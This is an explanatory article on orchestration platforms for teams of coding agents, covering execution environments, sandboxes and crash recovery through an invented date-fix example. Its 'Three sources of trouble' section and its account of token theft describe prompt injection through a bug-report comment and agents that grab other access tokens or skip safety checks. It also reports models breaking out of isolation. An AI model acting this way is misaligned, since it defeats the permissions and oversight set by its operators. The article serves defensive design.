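# Agent orchestration platforms for teams of coding agents: sandboxes, tool permissions, messages and traces

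## What is an agent orchestration platform, and what is it for?

An agent orchestration platform is software that runs and coordinates several AI agents working on one job. In software development, the job is usually a change to a code repository, such as a bug fix or a new feature. The agents read and write the code. The platform configures and starts the agents, gives each a place to run the code, limits which tools each may use, carries messages between them and records what they do. Companies run teams of agents in the hope of getting more done than one agent can. They need the platform because several agents with shell access to the same repository can also do several times as much damage as one.

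### From one model call to a team

A language model takes in text and returns text. It cannot edit a file, run a test or recall yesterday's session (*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, 2026). A programmer who pastes an error message into a chat window and copies the answer back into an editor does these things for the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call as the limiting case of an agent, one that gives one answer and takes no action on the outside world.

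Tool calls remove the copying. A developer describes some tools to the model (each tool's name, parameters and purpose), and the model's output can then include a structured request, for example to run the test file for the date parser. The model still only produces text, and an ordinary program reads the request, runs the command and puts the result into the next model call. Small details of a tool's design matter a good deal. Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents* describes an agent built for SWE-bench, a benchmark made of real GitHub issues. The model kept getting relative file paths wrong after the agent had left the root directory, and the mistakes stopped when the developers changed the tool to require absolute paths.

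An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The model chooses the order of these steps as it goes, whereas in what Anthropic calls a workflow, a programmer fixes the path in code. The agent's loop ends when the model returns a final answer instead of another tool call, or when it meets a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

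The harness is the program that runs the agent's loop. It calls the model, passes on its tool calls and manages what the model sees. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) notes that the term has no settled definition and divides a harness into eight components. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) defines it by four conditions: a loop, tools that can change the environment, context selected for the task, and at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates. The last condition is the most demanding. A cap on the number of tool calls meets it. Log entries and prompt instructions don't, because logging doesn't affect the run and the model may ignore instructions.

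It is easy to underestimate how much an agent's performance depends on its harness, the software around the model. Gertler and colleagues collect comparisons that vary the harness and keep the model fixed. In the most striking one, Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 mobile-development tasks in one harness and six in another, but this is weak evidence because the numbers are small and the computing effort wasn't equalised. A firmer result comes from 169 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, where a package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. So when an agent makes a mistake such as deleting a branch, attributing it to the model alone usually overlooks the harness's role.

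Osmani (2026), in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, a write-up of a conference talk, names three limits of a single agent loop: a large codebase overflows one context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), an agent that handles everything doesn't specialise in anything, and helpers without a shared task list cannot coordinate. The simplest remedy is a lead agent that divides the work and starts subagents, each of which does one piece and returns a result. The lead starts a subagent through a tool call. In the harness of *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), for example, the lead calls a delegation tool with a task description, and the harness creates a worker with its own context window and role prompt. Those workers cannot message anyone while they run. Agents set up as teammates can message each other without going through the lead. In one of Osmani's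 demonstrations, the agent building a search service sends the format of its answers to the agent building the search page. Osmani also claims that three focused agents consistently beat one generalist given three times as long, but he offers no measurements.

Research groups built the early tools for this in 2023 and 2024. AutoGen (2023) let developers program conversations among several agents. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes AutoGen, MetaGPT and similar frameworks as managing workflows, retries and messages between agents, with security either missing or optional. SWE-agent and OpenHands, both from 2024, were built to repair software from end to end. SWE-agent's main contribution was an interface to files and commands designed for a model instead of a person, while OpenHands ran its agents in an isolated environment with a command line and a web browser. *A Deterministic Control Plane for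 LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a shift since 2023 from such standalone systems to agents that work within a programmer's editor and take their settings from files in each project. By March 2026, when Osmani surveyed the field, teams of agents had become a product feature: Claude Code had an experimental team mode, desktop programs ran several agents side by side, and cloud services took a task and returned finished code for review.

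### Four services

When several coding agents work on one repository, they can fail in ways that a single agent doesn't. Two agents may edit the same file, or one may test code that another has only half rewritten. The build can break without anyone being able to tell whose change broke it. An agent orchestration platform provides four services to deal with these problems: sandboxes, tool permissions, messages and traces.

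The execution environment includes the place where an agent's commands run and everything those commands can reach. It has to keep agents from overwriting each other's work and from accessing things they shouldn't. Many platforms keep agents' work separate with git worktrees, which are working directories attached to one repository, each with its own branch checked out. A worktree doesn't stop a process from reading the programmer's private keys elsewhere on the machine. Preventing that requires a sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, processes and networks the agent's code can reach. InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Experimental Multi-Agent Orchestration Testbed Scion* (2026) describes an experimental Google platform that provides both by giving each agent a container, a worktree and credentials.

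Tool permissions are the rules by which the platform allows a tool call, refuses it or sends it to a person for approval. They prevent harm that an agent could do with access it legitimately has. Gertler and colleagues show why permissions should be kept distinct from the sandbox, though readers often confuse the two. A perfectly isolated process can still delete a week of work inside its own workspace if its permissions are too loose, and even a strict approval rule cannot constrain a process that has already escaped the sandbox.

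Agents use messages to maintain a shared understanding of the job. Without them, two agents might do the same work, or one might build against an interface that another has already changed. Osmani's team mode combines direct messages with a shared task list, where a blocked task becomes available once the work it depends on is complete.

Finally, a trace is the timed record of a run. It helps people locate the source of an error they have noticed, though it does not prevent the agent from making that error in the first place. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) retell a case from Anthropic's Claude Research, in which a lead agent sends subagents out to search in parallel. Users complained that the system missed easy-to-find information. The developers could not tell whether bad queries, a poor choice of sources or broken tools were to blame until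 they added tracing to the live system.

### The example team

An invented example illustrates the services. A company runs a web service for bookings, and its customers enter dates as text. The parser reads the first number as the month unless that number is greater than 12. It reads 25/12/2026 correctly, but when a customer in Madrid types 03/04/2026 for the third of April, the service books the fourth of March without showing an error. The existing tests pass because they all use dates late in the month.

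Four agents share the job. The lead reads the bug report, divides the work, assigns it and combines the results. The tester writes a test that fails on the current code, and later runs the whole test suite. The implementer changes the parser so that it follows the regional setting in the customer's account. The reviewer reads the changes and comments on them without editing anything. When the reviewer has no more objections, the lead opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge one branch of the repository into another. The agents' work ends there, and a person decides whether to merge.

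Platforms usually keep such a description in a file. Scion, for instance, builds agents from templates, according to Google Cloud. In outline, and in no particular product's syntax, the team looks like this:

```yaml
team: date-fix
repository: booking-service
task: "03/04/2026 is read as 4 March for day-first customers"
finish: open a pull request; a person decides on the merge

agents:
  lead:        divide and assign the work, open the pull request
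  implementer: change the date parser
  tester:      write a failing test, then run the full suite
  reviewer:    read the changes and comment, edit nothing

execution_environment:   # empty
tool_permissions:        # empty
messages:                # empty
traces:                  # empty
```

The file currently describes a division of labour but sets no limits. The instruction "Edit nothing" is a request to a model, so it does not count as a control under Macedo's test.

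### Reliability, auditability, containment

Three outcomes decide whether a way of filling those slots is any good.

Reliability is how often the finished work does what the people who asked for it needed. Passing tests are evidence of this, but not proof. Suppose the implementer switches the parser to day-first order for everyone. The new test passes, but every American customer now gets the wrong date. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a retest of plausible-looking SWE-bench fixes in which 29.6% were incorrect or broke other behaviour. Models have improved a great deal since then, but incorrect work can still pass because tests check only some of the behaviour that users need.

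A run is auditable if someone who did not watch it can reconstruct it from its records, including which agent made a given change, on whose instruction, after reading what, and under which permission. The records also have to identify the software. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) stresses that an update to the harness can alter an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. A log that records only the model may therefore not explain why two runs differed.

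Containment measures whether every action stayed within the files, networks and powers that people granted. A blocked attempt to exceed those limits counts as contained, but it should still be recorded.

A team can do well on one of these and badly on another. It can repair the date bug but publish an access key in the process, or cause serious damage while keeping an accurate log of everything it did. A team with no network or write access is well contained, but it can't repair anything.

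### Three sources of trouble

An agent makes an honest mistake when it acts on a false belief. For example, the tester might empty a database that it thinks is a scratch copy but that the whole company is using. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the typical honest mistake as misjudging how far an action's effects reach.

Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. It can happen because the harness puts the user's request, the repository's files and the output of every tool into one context window as text, and the model has to work out which words carry authority. For example, a stranger might add a comment to a bug report asking whoever fixes the bug to send the service's configuration file to a certain address "to check the time zone". An agent that reads the report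 may comply, using its own access rights. In a team, the lead may also copy the stranger's request into an assignment for another agent. That agent sees an order from its lead, and if it is a subagent, the order takes the place of the user's message. Anthropic points out that such tasks "look fully authorized".

Models have become harder to fool in this way. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison relayed the results of a test that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier reviews most actions. But the attempts came from 72 scenarios, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%, and a real attacker can keep rewriting the text. A later post by Willison (2026) discusses an attack in which the classifier let a malicious process start and then blocked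 the agent's command to stop it.

The remaining source of trouble is an agent that knowingly exceeds its task. "Knowingly" here means only that the limit was in the agent's context, nobody had misled it, and it acted past the limit anyway. In one entry in Anthropic's incident log, an agent met a login error and searched configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking. In another, a safety check stopped a deployment, and the agent ran the command again with an option that skips the check. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and distinguishes it from misalignment, in which an agent pursues a goal of its own. The company wrote that it did not "currently see" misalignment in practice, but that was before July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of isolation during internal security evaluations. The distinction depends on motive, which is hard to infer from a log. Overeagerness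 is also hard to distinguish from error. For example, Anthropic counts an agent as overeager when it deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction.

Anthropic argues that the defence is to block the action, whatever its cause. That is right for a single action, but the causes differ in what happens after the block. A mistaken agent has no particular reason to try again, whereas an attacker can reword the injected text until something works, and an agent set on finishing its task may look for another way to get the same result. A barrier with one gap might therefore hold for months against mistakes but only for hours against an attacker or a persistent agent.

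Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its part of the job requires. The reviewer in the date-fix team needs to read changes and perhaps run the tests, so it is not given permission to edit files or push code. It therefore cannot do either, even if text hijacks it.

Defence in depth means placing several limits in sequence, so that an action does harm only if it passes all of them. It helps to the extent that the limits fail for different reasons. The coding agent in *From Translation to Superset* (2026) checks each tool call against written policy, then submits it to a guardian component or the user for approval, and then runs it inside a sandbox.

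## Where do the agent loop, the code and the record run?

The first empty slot in the date-fix team's file is the execution environment. Before anyone picks a kind of sandbox for it, three things need a place: the harness's loop, the commands that the model asks for, such as an edit to the parser or a test run, and the session log, an append-only record of a run's events kept outside the model's context. When a developer works on a laptop, all three are usually on that same machine, which is reasonable for one agent with a person watching. A company that hosts agents for many customers has to decide deliberately where each part goes, and its choice affects what a crash destroys and what a hijacked command can reach.

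In a coupled design, the harness, the sandbox and the session log share one container, which is a group of processes with its own view of the file system and the network. In a separated design, each is its own service and communicates with the others through a few fixed calls.

### What went wrong with one container

Anthropic has tried both designs on Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents on its own servers. The service began with everything in one container, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives three sensible reasons: editing a file was a direct call to the operating system, nobody had to design interfaces between services, and earlier models couldn't work across several machines.

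When a container failed, its session was lost, because the session's record was stored inside it. When a container only stopped responding, engineers had to get it working again. Operations engineers call such a server a "pet", as opposed to "cattle", which are interchangeable servers that can be replaced when they fail.

Finding the cause of a failure was harder still. The engineers could observe a running session only through a stream of events sent over a network connection, where a bug in the harness, a lost packet and a dead container all looked alike. To learn more, they had to open a shell inside the container. But the container often also held a customer's data, so in practice they could not debug it.

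The harness was also designed on the assumption that everything it worked on would be in its own container. Customers who wanted Claude to work on systems in their virtual private cloud, a closed network rented from a cloud provider, had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

The container also held access tokens alongside the code the model had just written. To get the tokens, an attacker only had to use injected text to make Claude read its own environment. The attacker could then start new sessions without restrictions and give them work. Anthropic responded by keeping the tokens where the sandbox cannot reach them.

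Anthropic gives no count of lost sessions or leaked tokens, and its post also promotes the product that replaced the old design. Even without a count, it is clear how sessions could be lost, since a log kept only on a container's disk disappears with the container.

### Five calls between the parts

Anthropic announced Managed Agents as a public beta on April 8, 2026, the date on Anthropic's *Agenti Claude gestiti* (2026), the Italian edition of its launch post. In the separated version, the harness runs outside the container and treats it as one more tool. Five calls connect the parts:

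- `execute(name, input) → string` is how the harness uses a sandbox or any other tool. It sends a name and an input and gets text back. The harness has no information about what is at the other end, which could be a container or a phone.
- `provision({resources})` builds a new container from a standard recipe.
- `emitEvent(id, event)` adds one event to the session log while the loop runs.
- `getSession(id)` returns the event log of a session.
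- `wake(sessionId)` starts a fresh harness for a session whose old harness has died.

In an ordinary step of the date-fix run, the implementer's model outputs a request to run the date tests. The harness records the request with `emitEvent` and passes the command to the container with `execute`. The container runs the tests and returns their output as a string. The harness records this output too and adds it to the next model call.

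A long run outgrows the model's context window, so the harness compacts the context, replacing older messages with a summary. If the summary omits a detail that matters later, the model can't recover it from its context. The log still has the original messages, and another call, `getEvents()`, fetches a slice of the log by position, such as the events just before a particular edit.

Anthropic also wanted narrow interfaces because harnesses go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it neared the end of its context window, so the engineers made the harness reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, which made the resets unnecessary. When the harness, sandbox and log are separate, a company can replace the harness without changing the other two.

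### Two crashes

Suppose each agent on the date-fix team has its own container. Forty minutes into the run, the implementer has rewritten part of the parser but hasn't committed the change. It is running the test suite when its container runs out of memory and crashes.

In the coupled design, the implementer is lost with its container, which held its loop, edits and history. The lead can tell only that no answer comes. Anything that had already left the container survives, such as commits the implementer had pushed or messages the lead had received. The lead has to start a new implementer from the original assignment, and no one can later look up why the first one changed the parser as it did.

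In the separated design, if the container dies while the harness is waiting for `execute` to return, the harness catches the failure and passes it to the model as a tool-call error, much as it would report a failed test. If the model retries, `provision` can supply a new container. The loop keeps running, and the log includes the crash.

Rebuilding a container from a recipe produces a clean copy of the repository, so edits that weren't committed before the crash are lost. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the service saves a checkpoint of a session's container when the session goes idle. An implementer in the middle of a test run isn't idle, so its latest edits wouldn't be in a checkpoint.

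The model can redo the edit, because the log contains the text of every change made through the file-editing tool. But it first has to detect that the edit is missing, even though its context still records the edit as successful. If it reruns the tests in the new container, they will fail on the old parser, and it may treat a correct fix as wrong. A simple protection is to have the implementer commit and push to its own branch after each step, so that the recipe can fetch that branch.

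The harness can also crash while the container stays healthy. In the coupled design, the edited parser may still be on the container's disk, but the process driving the work is dead, and anyone who wants the file has to open a shell in a container that also holds the customer's data. In the separated design, the platform calls `wake`, and the new harness calls `getSession`, reads the log and continues from the last event. The container still holds the edited parser, so this time even the uncommitted work survives.

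Recovery from the log still has a gap when the old harness sends a command and crashes before recording the result. The new harness then finds a request without an answer, and the log alone doesn't show whether the command ran. This hardly matters for the test suite, since running it twice takes only a few extra minutes. But if the lead's harness crashes while the lead is opening the pull request, retrying without checking can open a second one. Someone therefore still has to decide which actions are safe to repeat. Anthropic's engineers don't explain how Managed Agents handles such half-finished calls, though Anthropic's *Session operations* lists a "rescheduling" status for a session that is retrying automatically after a transient error.

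This example gave each agent its own container, but in the multi-agent mode that comes with Managed Agents, all agents in a session share one sandbox, one file system and the session's stored credentials, according to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*. Each agent keeps its own conversation history. If the shared sandbox died during the implementer's test run, the tester's uncommitted test would be lost too. OpenAI's hosted agents work the same way, and OpenAI notes that creating a subagent does not create another environment. Since each Managed Agents session gets its own sandbox, a company that wants four containers can run four sessions, but it would have to connect the four agents itself because the built-in delegation works only within a single session.

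### Faster first responses

The separation also shortened the wait for an answer. In the coupled design, a session could not call the model until its container was ready. The service had to clone the repository, start the process and fetch pending events, even for a session that never ran a command. With the two separated, the model can start immediately, and the service provides a container when the agent needs one.

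Anthropic reports that the change cut the median time to first token by roughly 60% and the 95th percentile, which only one session in twenty exceeds, by over 90%. Time to first token is the wait between accepting a task and producing the first piece of a response. The larger drop among the slowest sessions makes sense if slow containers caused their delays.

These figures come from what Anthropic calls "our testing". Anthropic gives no absolute times and doesn't describe the workload, and it compares the results with its own earlier design, not a competitor's product. The figures measure only latency, so they are no evidence that code can't escape the sandbox or reach the tokens.

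In the date-fix team, the lead would gain more than the tester. The lead can read the bug report and plan the work before any container exists. The tester needs to run code almost immediately, so it would still have most of its wait for a container, only slightly later.

### OpenHands moved the other way

The developers of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent from 2024, learned nearly the opposite lesson from their own failures. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete redesign of the agent as a software development kit (SDK), a library other developers can build on. The old version, V0, ran the agent in one process and all of its tool calls in a separate Docker container. Either could crash while the other kept running, which left inconsistent records of the state of the work and corrupted the session. The new version, V1, runs the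 agent loop and the tools in a single process by default and makes the sandbox optional.

The team ran V0 and V1 side by side for real users for 15 days and counted the errors in the logs. V0 had 78.0 errors per thousand conversations that came from OpenHands itself rather than the model provider. V1 had 30.0, a reduction of 61%. Most of V0's errors arose on the connection between its two halves: 43.0 per thousand from failed authentication, 18.8 from containers that weren't ready yet, and 3.1 from dropped connections and timeouts. V1 had none of these. Most of its remaining errors came from one bug in the code that summarises old messages, which the team has since fixed.

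This was not a controlled experiment. Wang and colleagues don't report assigning users to versions at random, and V1 also changed the configuration system and much else. The kinds of error still make the explanation convincing, because a process doesn't need to authenticate to itself over a network. The count doesn't measure how much work users lost when something failed.

Separating the loop from the code can still work if there is a single authority on what has happened. V0 had two processes that could each hold a different version of events. In Managed Agents the log is the only authority, so the harness can die without losing anything. V1 has a single authority too. Both teams ended up with an append-only log and disagree only about where the loop should run. Running the loop next to the code avoids a class of network failures, but running it elsewhere lets it survive the death of the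 container and keeps the model's code away from whatever the loop can access. The case for accepting the extra failures of a separate loop gets stronger as agents read more untrusted text.

V1 records each message, tool call and result as an event with an identifier, a time and a source, and events can't change afterwards. One object, the conversation state, holds everything that can change. If a developer turns on persistence, the SDK writes each event to disk as a small file. After a crash, it loads the saved state, replays the events and looks for any action without a matching result, such as the half-finished call in the crash described above. As in Managed Agents, a summary changes what the model sees but leaves the full log intact.

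Wang and colleagues measured how much time logging adds by replaying 433 recorded conversations from SWE-bench Verified, with 39,870 events in total. Saving an event took a median of 0.20 milliseconds. Recovery took a median of 7.4 milliseconds, and 32.1 milliseconds for the longest conversation, which had 358 events. (The "under 20 ms" in the paper's text fits only the replay step.) A model call usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds, so the delay is no reason to go without a log. However, the test used local files, and the recovery times don't include building a new container and restoring its files.

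The SDK lets a developer move an agent from a laptop to a container by changing a few lines of code. If the developer gives the SDK a folder on the laptop, it runs the whole loop in the developer's own process and passes the agent's commands straight to the machine's shell, so a mistaken command to delete files deletes the developer's files. If the developer gives it a Docker workspace, the SDK sends the agent's configuration to a server inside the container, and that server runs the loop and streams the events back.

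The loop therefore moves into the sandbox with the code, and the design stays coupled. If the container failed, the implementer's loop would stop too. The team could resume the conversation only if the operator had stored the event files outside the container.

Putting the loop and the tools together doesn't seem to have made the agent worse. With Claude Sonnet 4, both versions solved 68.0% of SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score rose from 64.6% to 72.8%, which the team attributes to V1's support for the model's extended reasoning. But the benchmark measures single agents on single repairs, and the team says that coordinating several agents needs further design.

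### OpenAI hosts the loop and lets the customer host the code

OpenAI opened its Agents API as a public beta on September 10, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), OpenAI runs the agent loop, using the harness behind its coding agent, Codex. Developers can run the agent's code in OpenAI's sandbox, on their own infrastructure or with a partner such as Modal or Cloudflare. The harness is open source, so developers can read the loop's code.

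A company that hosts the code itself runs a small program called an executor in its sandbox. The executor opens an outbound connection to OpenAI, receives commands over it and returns the results. OpenAI manages the session and the customer manages the machine, so either can outlast the other, and OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle* describes what happens then. If the connection drops in the middle of a turn, a tool call can fail even though the turn completes, and nothing restarts the interrupted command. When new input arrives, the API waits up to five minutes for the executor to connect, and after that the submission fails. A replacement machine doesn't recover the old files, even if it has the same environment identifier. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that it can recover input that was still pending when a process crashed.

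So if the date-fix team's implementer lost its container, its session would survive, but its uncommitted parser would be lost unless the company had saved the files in its own storage or snapshots. With OpenAI's hosted sandbox, OpenAI publishes copies of the files in one output folder when a turn completes, and those copies remain available after the sandbox expires. An edit that the implementer was making when the sandbox failed would still be lost.

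Developers who want to run the loop themselves can use OpenAI's Agents SDK, a separate product. OpenAI's guide to using the SDK with sandboxes, *Sandbox Agents*, accepts running the harness inside the sandbox as convenient for prototypes, but warns that this puts control of the agent inside the same boundary as the code the model directs. The guide also distinguishes three kinds of saved state. `RunState` holds the harness's state, including where the agent is in its work and any approvals. Session state lets the program reconnect to a sandbox that still exists. A snapshot holds the contents of the workspace and can fill a new sandbox. After a harness crash, the team needs `RunState` and session state. After a container crash, it needs a snapshot, which even a perfect event log cannot replace.

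A vendor that hosts the loop also keeps the record. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the service stores conversation history, sandbox state and outputs on Anthropic's servers, so it does not qualify for zero data retention or for the agreement that US law requires of companies handling health data. OpenAI's *Agents API* also rules out zero data retention, even with a self-hosted sandbox.

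Anthropic offers self-hosting to teams whose code and files must never leave their own environment. The files do stay there, but customers can easily overlook that command output does not. The model needs that output to do its work, and the output is also stored in the session log on Anthropic's servers. If the tester prints a few booking records to check how the service stored a date, those records stay in the log until somebody deletes the session.

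### The team's first layer, and what platforms do by default

The date-fix agents will read a public bug report, which anyone can write to, so the separated design suits them. Each agent gets its own container, and a crash in one then leaves the others' work alone. The price is that the company has to connect four sessions itself. In the team's file, that gives:

```yaml
execution_environment:
  agent_loop:    outside the sandboxes, one harness per agent
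  code:          one container per agent, built from a recipe on first use
  session_log:   separate store, out of reach of the agents' code
  file_recovery: implementer and tester push to their own branches after each step
  sandbox_kind:  # empty
```

Few platforms give a team all of this without extra work. Claude Code's agent teams are about as tightly coupled as a team can be. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes the feature as experimental and off by default. All teammates run inside the lead's terminal unless the user chooses separate panes. If the terminal closes, the task list survives on disk, but the teammates don't come back when the user resumes the session, and the lead may keep messaging teammates that no longer exist.

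The hosted services isolate sessions from one another, but by default they let code in a session send data anywhere. Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* lists unrestricted networking as the default for environments that developers create through the API, and OpenAI's hosted sandbox allows outbound traffic unless the developer or a template restricts it.

LangGraph is a general framework for building agents, made by the company LangChain. Its row in the table below covers version 1.0.2 as of October 2025 and is based on a feature comparison by Wang and colleagues, who build a competing product.

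| Platform | Where the loop runs | Where code runs | Default isolation | Messages between agents | How traces get out | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code agent teams (experimental) | In the lead's terminal; separate panes optional | On the same machine | Teammates can overwrite each other's files; sandbox default undocumented on the teams page | Any teammate to any other | Transcripts viewable in the terminal; export undocumented on the teams page | Anthropic, October 2026 |
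| Claude Managed Agents (beta) | Anthropic's servers | Anthropic's sandbox or the customer's | One sandbox per session, shared by its agents; network open if created through the API | Between the lead and its subagents | Event history through the API; timeline in the web console | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| OpenAI Agents API (beta) | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI's sandbox, a partner's or the customer's | Hosted: one workspace per session, shared by its agents; outbound network open | Between the main agent and its subagents | Event stream, which is not a full transcript; saved items and turns | OpenAI, October 2026 |
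| OpenAI Agents SDK with sandboxes | The developer's application | Local process, Docker or a hosted provider | Depends on the provider that the developer picks | Handoffs from one agent to another | Through the developer's own harness | OpenAI, undated guide |
| OpenHands SDK | With the tools: in the developer's process or in the container | The developer's machine or a container | None; the sandbox is optional | A parent delegates and waits for results | Event files; live stream from the agent server | Wang and colleagues, 2026 |
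| LangGraph 1.0.2 | The developer's program or a LangGraph server | Wherever the developer arranges it | No built-in sandbox | Delegation to subagents; direct messages not assessed | Not assessed | Wang and colleagues, October 2025 |

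## How does a sandbox isolate an agent's code?

The date-fix team's file has no entry yet for `sandbox_kind`, the setting that determines how much of a machine the agents' commands can reach. It matters because the tester runs the test suite, an ordinary program that executes whatever code the implementer's model has just written, along with every library the project installs.

Sandboxes differ mainly in how they handle a program's access to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program can do arithmetic on its own, but to open a file, start another program or send data over a network, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Because the kernel has full control of the machine, an agent's code that can make system calls to the host's kernel could exploit a flaw in it to escape the sandbox. Weaker sandboxes restrict what those calls can access, while stronger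 ones keep most of them from reaching the host's kernel.

### Worktrees and process sandboxes

A git worktree keeps agents' files apart but doesn't restrict what the agents can do. Rackis (2026), in *Introducing Sandcastle*, explains the problem that worktrees solve. If a developer starts four agents in separate terminals in the same project directory, each agent can create a branch, but the directory can have only one branch checked out at a time, so the agents change files that the others are using.

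Worktrees prevent this, but the agents still share everything else, including the repository's history, the user's home directory, the network and any local database. A command in one worktree can write to another by naming its path. If two agents start the booking service on the same network port, the second copy fails.

A process sandbox is a set of rules that the operating system enforces on a running program. macOS has a built-in system called Seatbelt, in which the kernel checks what a program tries to do against a written policy. Linux offers several smaller tools. Bubblewrap starts a program with a restricted view of the file system. Landlock lets a program restrict its own access to files without administrator rights, and the programs it starts inherit the restriction. Seccomp limits which system calls a program can make.

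Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands uses Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can by default write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directory the user has added. The same limits apply to every program the command starts. Commands can also read the rest of the home directory unless the developer adds a rule to prevent it. They still work on the developer's real files and share a kernel with everything else on the laptop.

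Claude Code's file-editing tools, local MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) run outside this command sandbox. The sandbox is off by default, and if a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the developer has configured Claude Code to exit instead. Anthropic therefore considers the command sandbox insufficient for fully unattended runs. Its sandbox-runtime package applies the same operating-system rules to the whole Claude Code process.

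Process sandboxes suit short commands because they need little preparation. *Sandlock* (2026), a design for confining agent code on Linux, argues that setting up a container or a microVM can be excessive for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds. The design goal, which is not a measured result, is to start in under 10 milliseconds without administrator rights. The design also captures file changes so a user can preview them before keeping or discarding them.

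### Containers and gVisor

A container combines two features of the Linux kernel. Namespaces give its processes their own view of files, network and other processes. Control groups, or cgroups, cap the memory and processor time those processes can use. A tester in a container can't see the developer's home directory unless someone mounts it there, and a test that keeps allocating memory reaches the container's cap before it exhausts the machine's memory.

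All the containers on a machine share the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in microVMs, points out that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them. Anthropic rates the isolation strength of containers as "setup dependent". For example, a container with the developer's home directory mounted inside it protects very little.

Containers are nevertheless the usual choice for coding agents. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek trains and evaluates its agents. The platform offers containers, microVMs, full virtual machines and a service for very short tasks. Containers handle most software engineering work, while microVMs are for tasks that are security-sensitive or need stronger separation between users.

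gVisor is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program between a container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls and answers most of them with its own code. Malicious code in the container would first have to exploit a flaw in gVisor, and Anthropic notes that even then it would have only limited access to the real kernel. Adding gVisor can be easy. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, an add-on to the widely used system for managing containers, needs one extra field in a sandbox's configuration.

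gVisor slows each system call it intercepts. Code that only computes should run at close to full speed, but a test suite that opens thousands of small files is delayed each time. gVisor also has to reproduce the kernel's behaviour exactly, and *Sandlock* warns of compatibility problems with build tools that depend on fine details of system calls. A team that wants to run its tester under gVisor should first check that the test suite passes there and measure how long it takes.

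### MicroVMs

A microVM has its own kernel, called the guest kernel. On the host, a program called a virtual machine monitor runs the microVM and imitates the few hardware devices it needs, such as a disk. Firecracker, the best-known monitor for microVMs, leaves out most of the devices of a full virtual machine. According to *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, Amazon's Lambda and Fargate services use Firecracker, as do the agent sandboxes of E2B and Vercel.

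*SideKernel* argues that microVMs are safer than containers because the agent's code can't reach the host's kernel. An attacker would have to break out of the virtual machine monitor, which is a much smaller target. But Anthropic says virtual machines aren't automatically more secure than gVisor, because their security depends heavily on the monitor and the devices it emulates. *SideKernel* doesn't rank Seatbelt against containers or microVMs, because the ranking would depend on the kind of attack.

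### One test run in a container and in a microVM

Suppose the tester's model issues the command `make test`. The harness sends it to the container, where a small program starts a shell and the shell starts the test runner. The runner makes a system call to open the file that holds the date tests. The host's kernel looks up the path in the container's namespace and returns the container's copy of the file. When the runner starts four worker processes, the kernel creates them and counts their memory towards the container's cap. The date comparisons run directly on the processor, without involving the kernel. The output and exit code then go back to the harness.

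In this case, the host's kernel performs every operation the tests request, and its checks are the only boundary keeping those operations within the container.

In a microVM, the command can arrive through a virtual socket, a direct channel between the host and the virtual machine. The runner makes the same system calls, but the guest kernel handles them. The guest kernel finds the test file in its own file system and creates the four workers, so they don't appear in the host's list of processes. The host gets involved only when the guest needs hardware. If the test file isn't in the guest's memory, the guest kernel requests the data from its virtual disk. The processor then passes control to the virtual machine monitor, which reads the data from a file on the host and returns it to the guest.

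Here the boundary runs along the imitation hardware. The host's kernel deals with the monitor, which to it is just one more program.

Both boundaries protect what lies outside the sandbox, but neither stops a test from deleting the parser inside it. Anthropic points out that, under any approach, the agent can still modify the project's code if the directory is mounted as writable, and can still leak data it can read if outgoing traffic is allowed.

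### What isolation costs

A microVM starts quickly. For Firecracker, Anthropic cites under 125 milliseconds, and *Tracekit Box* gives boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Both are general figures, not measurements on a machine already busy with agents.

Getting the project ready takes far longer than starting the sandbox. Cloudflare's *Backup and restore API for Sandbox SDK* (2026) notes that cloning a repository and installing its packages can take minutes. *SpecBox* (2026), which describes a system that prepares sandboxes before agents ask for them, notes that saved states can cut a microVM's start to milliseconds, but the agent still has to wait for the platform to attach the working environment and for the MCP servers to list their tools. For the date-fix team, choosing microVMs over containers would add a fraction of a second to a wait that might last a minute anyway.

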